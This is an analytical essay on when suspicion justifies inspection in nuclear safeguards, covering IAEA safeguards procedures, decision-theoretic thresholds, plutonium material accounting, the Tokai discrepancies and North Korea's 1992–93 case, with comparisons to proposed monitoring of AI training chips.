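# When suspicion justifies an inspection: triggers in nuclear and compute monitoring

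## From warning to inspection to enforcement: the steps and the decision rule

A monitoring regime is an arrangement under which an outside body checks whether states or companies keep a promise, usually a promise not to build something dangerous. The body usually has only indirect evidence of a violation, such as a figure that does not add up, a new building on a satellite photograph, or a tip from a foreign government. An unverified sign of a possible violation is called a warning. Some warnings are false alarms, raised when there is no violation, and some violations produce no warning, which is called a missed detection. A regime that acts on every warning will harass many innocent parties, but one that waits for certainty will often act too late. Every regime therefore has triggers, which are the written or unwritten conditions for moving from one step to the next, such as from questions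 to an inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the longest experience with such triggers. Its Director General runs the staff, called the Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. Its 35-member Board of Governors makes the political decisions. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state accepts checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA verifies that none of it goes into weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), here called the "model agreement", is the template for these agreements. Article 28 gives two objectives, which are to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk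 of early detection. Diversion is the removal of significant quantities of material for weapons or "for purposes unknown". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which making one nuclear explosive device can't be ruled out.

Most proposals to monitor artificial intelligence focus on the specialised chips on which companies train large models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, few firms can make them, and in such numbers they need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. The IAEA (1983) made a similar case for singling out nuclear material, which is easy to detect and measure accurately, and which in the early years was scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. But chips differ from nuclear material in several ways. They emit no radiation that would reveal their presence or past use. The same chip can run a permitted weather model one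 day and a prohibited training run the next, so a correct count of chips does not settle whether anyone has broken a rule. Large stocks are already in private hands. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, so a compute threshold (the amount of computation or number of chips above which a duty or prohibition applies) goes out of date, unlike a significant quantity of plutonium.

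### From a warning to access

The whole system rests on an assumption stated in Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*: a state that breaks its agreement will leave physical or informational anomalies that inspectors should be able to find. If they find none, the IAEA may conclude that the state complies. This conclusion is only as reliable as the detection probability, the chance that a given violation raises an alarm. It is also much stronger for the correctness of a state's declarations than for their completeness, meaning whether the state has declared everything.

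Anomalies appear in the three kinds of information listed in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022): the state's own reports, the results of the IAEA's own checks, and other material such as open sources and information from third parties. The Secretariat first asks the state for an explanation. It decides alone whether to ask, and the standard is low, since article 69 of the model agreement entitles it to amplifications or clarifications of any report so far as they are relevant to safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the state should answer within 30 days. The state must also send a special report within 72 hours, without being asked, if it believes that more than an agreed amount of material may have gone missing or that a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible.

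When answers do not satisfy the Secretariat, it next needs access, and routine inspections provide only limited access. Inspectors on a routine visit may see the accounting records and go to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have fixed in advance. They normally give 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others, but some visits may be unannounced. To inspect a building that is not among the agreed locations, the IAEA needs another legal basis.

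One such basis is the special inspection. Under article 73(b) the IAEA may make one if it considers that the information from the state and from routine inspections is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The test is whether the IAEA knows enough, so the Secretariat needs no evidence of a bomb programme to invoke it, and an innocent state with poor records can be subject to a special inspection.

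The difficulty is that under article 77 the two sides must "consult forthwith", and the IAEA may then obtain the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state does not agree, the slower option is discussion in the Board (article 21) and arbitration (article 22). Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators have another 30 to elect a third, so two months can pass before a tribunal exists. The faster option is article 18. If the Board, on a report from the Director General, decides that action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there has been no diversion, it can call on the state to act without delay, even if dispute procedures are under way. The Board used this formula against Iran in November 2022, when it demanded explanations for man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations (IAEA, 2023). Even then, the Board can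 only call on a state to give access. The IAEA concedes in its guidance that special inspections "have not often been carried out".

The other basis is complementary access, which exists only where a state has brought an Additional Protocol into force. The Board approved the model for these protocols in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme. The IAEA needs no warning sign to request access to a place on a declared nuclear site. It may do so selectively, to assure itself that nothing undeclared is there. For most other locations, it must have a question about the correctness and completeness of the state's declarations, or an inconsistency to resolve, which is still a light test. The IAEA puts the minimum notice at 24 hours, or two hours for a place on a site where inspectors are already inspecting or checking a plant's design, and less than two hours in exceptional circumstances.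 The 24-hour rule also covers "any location specified by the Agency" beyond declared sites, according to the protocol text quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

In return, the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify states' declarations, and it must give its reasons for each visit in writing. A state may request managed access to protect commercial or weapons-sensitive details, but this must not prevent inspectors from resolving their question. Powell's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), in which the US Secretary of State submitted the American protocol to the president, explains these limits as a way to balance more effective safeguards against the need to avoid undue interference with legitimate work.

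### From access to enforcement

Inspectors' results can bring a case to the UN Security Council in two ways. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, describe the one set out in the IAEA's Statute. Inspectors judge whether the state has complied, and the Director General reports any non-compliance to the Board. If the Board agrees, it finds the state in non-compliance, calls on it to correct the problem immediately, and must report the case to all member states, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The finding requires only a violation of the safeguards agreement, so a serious failure to declare material can be enough, even if no one can show that the material was for a weapon.

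The second route, article 19 of the model agreement, requires less. The Board may make the same reports without proof of diversion if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Blocking the inspectors for long enough can be sufficient for this finding, which places much of the burden of proof on the state. But the Board must take account of the assurance that safeguards have already provided, and it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Article 22 expressly excludes the finding from arbitration.

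The IAEA's own enforcement powers are limited to measures such as ending its assistance and asking for supplied material back. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize military action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It has no fixed standard of proof, and any of its five permanent members can veto a measure. The evidence therefore passes from technical staff to a board of governments and then to the smaller Security Council, and the consequences for the accused state grow at each step.

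### When a warning is strong enough

None of these legal tests mentions a probability. Whoever applies them still has to decide, somehow, whether a violation is likely enough to justify the next step, and elementary decision theory makes that judgement explicit. Let p be the probability of a violation given everything known so far. Let C be the cost of acting on an innocent party, and L the loss that the regime avoids by acting on a guilty one. Acting then brings an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worth acting when

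pL > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(C + L).

The threshold for acting rises with C, the harm from a false alarm, and falls with L, the harm from failing to act. For nuclear inspections, the model agreement shows roughly what C should include. Under Articles 4 and 5, the IAEA must avoid hampering a state's economic development, avoid undue interference in its plants, and protect its industrial secrets.

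Enforcement needs a higher probability than inspection because C is much larger. An innocent state that admits inspectors loses some working days and perhaps some confidentiality. Under sanctions, the same state loses trade and may leave the treaty altogether. A military strike can't be undone. L need not be any larger for enforcement, since both steps serve to stop the same violation. Inspecting an innocent party also tends to correct the mistake that led to the inspection, because it produces evidence, while sanctions produce very little.

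Take an example with invented but not outlandish numbers. A regime watches 10,000 sites, of which 2% are in violation. This 2% is the base rate, the frequency of violations before anyone considers a warning. The detection probability is 90%, and 5% of innocent sites set off a false alarm. The probability of a violation after an alarm is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%.

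Only about 27% of alarms are true, though many people expect something nearer 90%. Innocent sites outnumber violators by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces 490 false alarms against 180 true ones.

Suppose that inspecting an innocent site does 1 unit of harm and that inspecting a guilty one avoids a loss, L, of 10. The threshold for inspection is then 1/11, or about 9%. The 27% probability of guilt after the alarm is well above that, so the regime should inspect. If enforcement against an innocent party does 20 units of harm and L is still 10, the threshold for enforcement is 20/30, or about 67%, so the regime should not yet punish.

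Suppose an inspection finds proof in 80% of real violations and wrongly "finds" it in 1% of innocent cases. Inspecting all 670 alarms then gives the results below, rounded to whole sites.

| Group of sites | Violators | Innocent | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 0.2% |
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Alarm, then a positive inspection | 144 | 5 | 97% |
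| Alarm, then a negative inspection | 36 | 485 | 7% |

A positive result raises the probability of a violation to about 97%, well above the threshold for enforcement. A negative result lowers it to about 7%, just under the threshold for inspection, so the regime should leave the site alone unless new evidence turns up. But it should not treat the site as cleared, because 7% is still more than three times the base rate. Of the 200 violators, 56 go undetected, 20 because they never raised an alarm and 36 because the inspectors found nothing.

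A stricter calculation would include the inspection's own errors. Inspection catches only 80% of violators, which cuts the avoided loss to 8. It also sends 1% of innocent parties on to enforcement, at a loss of 20 each, which adds 0.2 to C. The threshold for inspection rises from 9% to about 13%, but the recommendation after the alarm stays the same.

The base rate matters much more. With these error rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 18 (90% divided by 5%), whatever the starting odds. If only one site in 500 were in violation, an alarm would mean a probability of about 3%, too low to justify even an inspection. If one in ten were, it would mean a probability of 67%, right at the threshold for enforcement. Two governments can accept the same alarm and the same error rates and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks the accused state is far more likely to cheat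 than the other does. Few nuclear violations are known, and there is no agreed base rate to settle the disagreement.

Refusal of access is also evidence of a violation, but it may be weaker evidence than inspectors feel it is, because innocent states also refuse, whether to protect military secrets or out of pride. If violators refused half the time and innocent parties one time in ten, a refusal after the alarm would raise the probability of a violation from 27% to about 65%, just below the bar for enforcement. Similar reasoning may explain why article 19 lets the Board refer a case to the Security Council when doubt persists, but leaves the more serious decision, whether to enforce, to the Council.

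The arithmetic rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the inspection's errors are independent of the alarm. If a forged document raised the alarm and inspectors then interpreted every ambiguous object in light of it, a positive result justifies much less than 97% confidence. The second is that the base rate doesn't change with the inspection policy. The IAEA counts deterrence among its objectives and expects better detection capabilities to deter more violations. If parties learned that the regime ignores alarms below a certain strength, more of them would probably cheat in ways that raise only weaker alarms, so L should include the violations that a reputation for inspecting prevents.

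### Detection lag and proof lag

The rule does not yet account for time. The detection lag runs from the start of a violation to the first warning, and the proof lag runs from that warning to a formal finding. To stop a violation rather than only punish it, the two lags plus the time enforcement takes to work must be shorter than the time the violator needs to finish. Finishing could mean obtaining enough plutonium for a bomb or completing a prohibited training run.

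Suppose a violator needs 12 months to complete the violation. A regime that receives a warning in month 4 but doesn't reach a finding until month 15 has proved the violation too late. A regime with worse sensors that receives its warning in month 9 but needs only one month to prove the case still has two months to act. A short detection lag is therefore not enough to show that a regime can stop a violation, and neither is a short proof lag, because the first warning might not come until month 13.

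An early controversy concerned this difference. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor, which was to come under IAEA inspection. Two years later the IAEA maintained that the inspections planned for the reactor would have been "more than adequate to detect any attempted diversion". *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that critics questioned whether safeguards would have detected misuse in time for corrective action. Even if the IAEA's assurance was correct, it did not address timing.

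Sensors and the frequency of checks largely determine the detection lag, for which the IAEA has numerical goals in the case of nuclear material. The proof lag depends on access and politics. Some steps have deadlines, such as 30 days for clarifications and 24 hours for complementary access, but article 77 sets no limit on consultations over a special inspection, and article 19 sets none on the Board's deliberations. Deadlines that suit a weapons programme of several years may be far too long for computing. If a clarification were requested at the start of a three-month training run, the run would be a third complete before the answer was due.

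Delay also changes the decision rule, because L shrinks as the violator gets closer to finishing and there is less left to prevent. If waiting cuts L from 10 to 5 in the example, the threshold for enforcement rises from 67% to 80%. Waiting then strengthens the case for enforcement only if the evidence gathered in the meantime raises p by more than the threshold rises, and a state that delays inspectors can keep them from gathering much evidence.

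## Plutonium accounting: a statistical alarm as trigger

Anyone who applies the cost-based decision rule needs a detection probability and a false-alarm rate, and usually has to guess both. Inspectors can calculate them at plants that handle plutonium, because the warning is a number, the difference between the amount of plutonium that should be in the plant and the amount measured there. The most important plants are reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract its plutonium, and plants that blend plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make new mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel.

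### How a material balance works

The operator draws up a balance for a set period, usually a year, with a physical inventory at each end. The result is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory.

The bracket is the amount of plutonium that should be in the plant according to its records. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and then finds 560 kg on hand, the MUF is 40 kg. A negative MUF means the plant appears to have gained material.

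Where the material stays in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other value as a problem to investigate. At a bulk-handling plant, where the material flows as liquid or powder, MUF would be zero only by coincidence, because every term in the equation carries a measurement error. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in closing the balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 25% for a separate store of waste. MUF can also include plutonium that is still in the plant. Some powder sticks in the cracks and corners of equipment, where it is called holdup, and other material ends up in scrap and sludge that are hard to measure accurately. Holdup can push MUF in the same direction year after year until someone takes the equipment apart.

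Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, σ, the typical size of the combined measurement errors. According to Burr, Bonner and colleagues in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, the system raises an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold set between 2σ and 3σ. Because a balance combines many separate measurements, its total error should follow a normal distribution. A plant where no material has been diverted would then exceed 2σ in about 2.3% of balances and 3σ in about 0.13%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed diversions.

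All this assumes that the operator's entries are honest, so inspectors re-measure a sample of his items. But an operator who knows σ can divert material without falsifying any entries, by taking an amount small enough to pass for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" and lists it among known forms of concealment.

### The goals of 1977

The model agreement does not specify the size of a significant quantity or the time allowed for detection. The IAEA left both questions to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts set up in 1975. In 1977 the group submitted figures for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability (Cochran, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, 2005). It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections,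 and the IAEA accepted them as guidelines, not requirements.

The timing goals are based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
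| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the error rates, the advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists the significant quantities and conversion times, but the agency now uses them differently. Between 1988 and 1995 it wrote the Safeguards Criteria, which set the frequency and intensity of checks for each type of plant, regardless of country. Under the current State-level approach, it maps the plausible routes by which a particular state could acquire one significant quantity and sets a performance target for each step. The target can still be a probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity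 within a given time. The Criteria remain the main basis for inspections in states that have no State-level approach.

The timeliness goals have weakened the most. An earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon, and inspectors use it to plan how often to visit. By 2005, the IAEA could already relax the goals for a state if it had concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

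### What one balance a year can detect

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contain about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, calculated in 2009 that with an uncertainty of 1%, σ would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. These figures describe the plant at full capacity. Japan recovered no additional plutonium from reprocessing in 2025, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association.

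To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the alarm threshold must be 1.645σ, or about 132 kg. If someone removes a quantity M, the measured MUF will scatter around M with the same standard error of 80 kg. For 95% of the possible results to lie above the threshold, M must exceed it by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that the balance detects with 95% probability is therefore

1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ ≈ 263 kg,

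or 33 significant quantities. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a figure of 246 kg for this plant. The formula is the same, and his lower result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

Miller's figure is the size of diversion that would have a 95% chance of triggering an alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, interprets it as the loss above which one could be 95% certain that a diversion had occurred. How certain one could be after an alarm also depends on how common diversions are and on whether holdup could explain the missing material.

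The test is much worse at detecting the loss of a single significant quantity, 8 kg. Such a loss is a tenth of σ and raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a one-bomb diversion by only 1.2, which makes it very weak evidence of one. To detect an 8 kg loss reliably with one balance a year, the plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput. Johnson thought that a σ of 0.7 to 0.8% of throughput might be possible at Rokkasho, but the detectable loss would still be around 200 kg.

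The IAEA knew this and, according to Lyman, adopted a relaxed "accountancy verification goal", set at the loss each plant's measurements could realistically detect. The revised Criteria of 1991 did not include the term. Lyman suspects that dropping it concealed how poor conventional accounting was, but others saw the change as a move to stricter standards.

### What more frequent balances gain

If the operator closes the balance more often, less plutonium passes through the plant in each period, so each balance has a smaller error. The table assumes an error of 1% of each period's throughput, a 5% false-alarm rate for each balance, and errors that are independent across balances.

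| Balance | Plutonium processed | σ | Loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of at least one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 5% |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 46% |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 93% |

Weekly balances would catch the sudden removal of one significant quantity, but an honest plant would almost certainly have a false alarm within the year. Any monitor that frequently repeats a test has this problem, including one that scans the workloads of computer chips. Raising the alarm threshold until each weekly test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% brings the yearly rate back to 5%, and increases the detectable sudden loss only to about 7 kg.

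A thief can defeat this arrangement by stealing slowly. Someone who removes 150 grams a week has 8 kg after a year, and each theft is only a tenth of that week's σ. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, and if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, which leaves a σ of about 11 kg for the year and a detectable loss of 36 kg. But an error that every balance shares, such as an error from a badly calibrated instrument, doesn't cancel. If all the error were of this kind, the yearly σ would be 80 kg again.

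Weekly balances are also hard to carry out. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point out that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the clean-out of equipment, so a plant that did one every week would have little time to operate. The alternative, near-real-time accountancy, uses instruments that estimate how much plutonium is inside the equipment while the plant runs. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. For a stock of only 50 kg, that would be an error of 3 kg, twice the weekly σ in the table.

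False alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore them or switch the alarms off. Lyman would still accept more false alarms. He argues that the public put up with stricter airport screening after the attacks of September 2001, and that plutonium deserves at least as much caution. His comparison omits the time needed to resolve an alarm. Airport staff can open a suitcase in a few minutes, while the discrepancies at Tokai, a nuclear site north-east of Tokyo, took years to explain.

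### The discrepancies at Tokai

A MOX fuel plant opened at Tokai in 1988, and its operator, the state corporation PNC, soon noticed plutonium sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material. PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built a system to measure the residue in place, with an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was residue, the measurement error was about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude with 95% confidence that at least one significant quantity was missing.

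The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and analyse the contents chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg, though not below 8 kg. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, officials admitted that they had known of the problem since 1988 but maintained that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue on a routine visit that April.

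Tokai's older reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003 The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported the government's announcement of a 206 kg shortfall since the plant opened in 1977. This was a shipper-receiver difference, not MUF. The science ministry (MEXT) explained in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on corrections to the plant's accounts, that the shippers' figure came from a computer estimate of how much plutonium each reactor had made. Staff at Tokai made the first measurement after dissolving the fuel. Some of the missing plutonium may therefore never have existed.

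In April 2003 the ministry reduced the gap to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal cladding, and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the plant had by then extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium from 1,003 tonnes of fuel, so the remaining gap was under 1% of the plutonium extracted. Lyman reasonably doubts that anyone could derive such precise figures from waste and cladding that are so hard to measure. Even if the figures are right, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities.

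| | MOX fuel plant | Reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 1988 | 1977 |
| First warning | 1988, to the operators | Unknown; total published January 2003 |
| Request for access | By 1994, to open the gloveboxes | By 1996, to sample the liquid waste |
| Access | Clean-out, 1994–1996 | Under an agreement of 1996 |
| Explanation | November 1996, for all but 10 kg or less | April 2003, for all but 59 kg |
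| Non-compliance finding | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | None |

Scrap from decades of MOX work was another problem at the site. It contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure to measure accurately. Even with a measurement error of 10%, a diversion would have had to exceed six significant quantities to be detected with 95% probability. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to analyse. Kuperman and colleagues found almost no public information about the outcome.

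None of this led to a non-compliance finding, although the IAEA's doubts about the fuel plant in 1994 came close to meeting article 19's test, an inability to verify that there has been no diversion. But the Board already had considerable assurance about Japan. Inspectors could test a physical explanation, and when PNC opened the gloveboxes, most of the plutonium was there. The IAEA conceded that the amounts sent to waste at the reprocessing plant had not been adequately measured, but its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that it "remains confident" that nobody had diverted material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003). The IAEA also expected the corrected figures to agree with its own verification data.

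Lyman blames the outcome on a reluctance to treat any unresolved discrepancy as a violation. Jinzaburo Takagi, a Japanese nuclear physicist and critic of the industry, complained in 1994 that North Korea was under attack over smaller amounts of plutonium. A low probability that Japan would divert plutonium can justify some difference in treatment, but not leaving a gap of several bombs' worth open for years. Inspectors could not have told from the accounts alone whether Japan had taken 8 kg.

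### What would deter a violator

Game theorists have worked out how high a detection probability must be to deter a violation. In the simplest inspection game, a state that violates gains g if nobody detects it and loses b if it is caught. A state that complies gets zero. With a detection probability p, violation does not pay when

g(1 − p) − bp ≤ 0, that is, when p ≥ g/(g + b).

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a state if its gain from a bomb equals its loss from being caught, but if the gain is nine times the loss, it takes 90%. The advisory group's 90 to 95% would deter a state whose gain is 9 to 19 times its loss. With the large plant's 6% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, the punishment would have to be some 15 times as large as the gain.

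*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, uses a fuller version that includes the loss, f, an innocent state suffers from a false alarm. If false alarms occur with probability α, compliance is worth −fα, and the required detection probability rises to (g + fα)/(g + b). A false-alarm rate of 5% barely changes the requirement. But if half of all innocent states were accused, and a false accusation did as much harm as being caught in a real violation, the requirement in the equal-stakes case would rise from 50% to 75%, because complying would no longer give a state much protection from accusation.

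The game's weak point is its assumption that an alarm leads to punishment, b, before the violator has obtained what it wanted. If only half of detected violators are punished, a 90% detection probability deters no better than a 45% one with certain punishment. If the state finishes its bomb first, it keeps g and suffers b afterwards, so deterrence requires pb ≥ g, and no detection probability is high enough when the state values the bomb more than avoiding the sanctions. The alarms at Tokai brought Japan no penalty, which was right if it was innocent, but a state planning a diversion could have learned from them that a large discrepancy leads to years of technical discussion.

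### Can surveillance make up for weak accounting?

Critics regard the timeliness goals as both inadequate and unattainable. Cochran notes that the one-month goal for separated plutonium is longer than the 7-to-10-day conversion time for metal, so an inspectorate could meet its goal and still detect a diversion too late. A month is also too short for the IAEA to report to its Board and for diplomacy to work. He believes that a large reprocessing plant could lose a significant quantity in about a month without detection. He would also cut the significant quantity by a factor of about eight, which would make accounting eight times harder.

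Two European cases support the critics of plutonium accounting. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before the plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005. They needed another month to find the leak. In 2001, the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had claimed that Thorp's near-real-time accountancy was fully operational. At the closed MOX fuel plant in Cadarache, France, the operator had estimated that 8 kg of plutonium was left in the equipment. Two weeks into a clean-up in 2009, workers had recovered 22 kg and expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg. Nobody stole plutonium in either case, but losses or errors of this size should have been easier to detect than a diversion of 8 kg.

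Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors don't rely on the balance alone. They also seal tanks of plutonium solution, put cameras over the spent-fuel pools, and can make random visits at short notice. A thief must get the material past these measures as well as hide the loss in the accounts. The US National Academies concluded that IAEA-style safeguards should detect any significant diversion from declared sites. If cameras and seals caught 90% of removals independently of the accounts, adding a balance with a 6% chance of detection would raise the total only to about 91%, so on this view detection at a large plant depends almost entirely on surveillance.

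This is a good answer to the claim that 8 kg could disappear, but the 90% is an assumption, so it gives up the main advantage of accounting, which is an error rate that outsiders can calculate. Kuperman and colleagues object that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover, and that surveillance is no substitute for better accounts. CNIC's *Data*, a commentary on Japan's plutonium figures for 2004 from Takagi's organisation, likewise calls balances the core of the system. Surveillance also can't settle an existing discrepancy. When a camera has failed or a seal has broken, inspectors have to measure the material again.

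### Facilities that nobody has declared

For declared plants, analysts can work out what an inspection achieves. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), by researchers at the IAEA and American institutions, simulated diversions of up to two significant quantities, using the number of items, the number of measurements and the known errors of the instruments. Analysts have none of these inputs for a hidden plant. It could be anywhere in the country, its supplies could come from anywhere in the world, and, as Listner and colleagues observe, it is not clear which signs would reveal it. They still want numbers for hidden plants, because the IAEA must divide its budget between declared plants and the search for secret ones, and measures whose effects can be calculated have an advantage in getting funded.

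They propose four ways to estimate the chance of missing a hidden facility. One is analogy. Full safeguards at a declared site miss about 10% of diversions, so the analyst assumes the same for a full set of intelligence measures, and halves the detection probability from 90% to 45% if the IAEA uses only half of them. This method is simple but almost impossible to validate. Another is to count historical cases and divide the number of undetected violations by the total. They concede that there are few cases. A worse problem is that violations still secret today are missing from the count, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

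A Bayesian method starts from the signs that a secret plant would probably produce and calculates how often they would push the probability of a violation above an alarm threshold. It needs a base rate for each state. Using the same rate for every state would avoid discrimination but, according to the paper, would hardly reflect reality. The remaining method divides the IAEA's analysis of information into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and estimates the errors of each step. If each step independently lost 5% of real violations, together they would lose about 23%. This breakdown shows where to improve the process, but it depends on having an error rate for each step.

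Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest between concealment and detection with abstract scores rather than probabilities, starting at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. They present the result as an aid to thinking rather than a prediction, because analysts lack the data for confident probabilities.

The IAEA appears to have taken a more practical course. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, infers from IAEA presentations that its targets for undeclared activities would specify how often staff carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, visits such as complementary access. Such targets are easy to check, but they measure effort, and the IAEA can meet them while a secret plant operates. The older timeliness goals have a similar weakness. Roberts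 (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA had apparently met those goals in all four but detected only North Korea's violation.

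## North Korea and Syria: a special inspection demanded and one never requested

The IAEA detected North Korea's violation by analysing a few samples, without using a plutonium balance. The analysis showed that the country's declaration was wrong but not by how much, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where it expected to find out. It had never before demanded one at a site that a state had not declared. North Korea refused. In 2008 the IAEA had similar grounds for a special inspection in Syria, where Israel had bombed a building that looked like a secret reactor, but never requested one.

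### How the samples contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, the list of nuclear material that a state's accounts start from. In the report it also declared a nearly complete reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, under the name Radiochemical Laboratory. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that North Korea had admitted to separating a few grams of plutonium in an experiment in 1975–77 and to running the new plant once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from its 5-megawatt reactor (IAEA 1993).

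Chemists can test such a history. Uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium turns into heavier isotopes such as plutonium-240, so the mix of isotopes shows how long the fuel was irradiated. Reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the liquid waste, and plutonium and waste from the same run should have the same mix. Reprocessing also removes americium, which builds up again as plutonium-241 decays, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified.

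North Korea's samples failed these tests. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992. The composition of the waste did not match the declared plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium and also waste it had not shown the inspectors. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had run the plant several times, though it admitted to only one run. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two mismatched gloves, each of which must have a missing partner.

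The inspectors had some luck. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former IAEA staff by an American national laboratory, recounts that the agency's work in Iraq had just greatly improved its ability to analyse tiny traces. North Korea had no obligation to let inspectors wipe surfaces for such traces, but it agreed because it did not know how much a laboratory could learn from them. A state that has studied this case would be more careful, so the success is weak evidence of how likely inspectors are to detect later violators.

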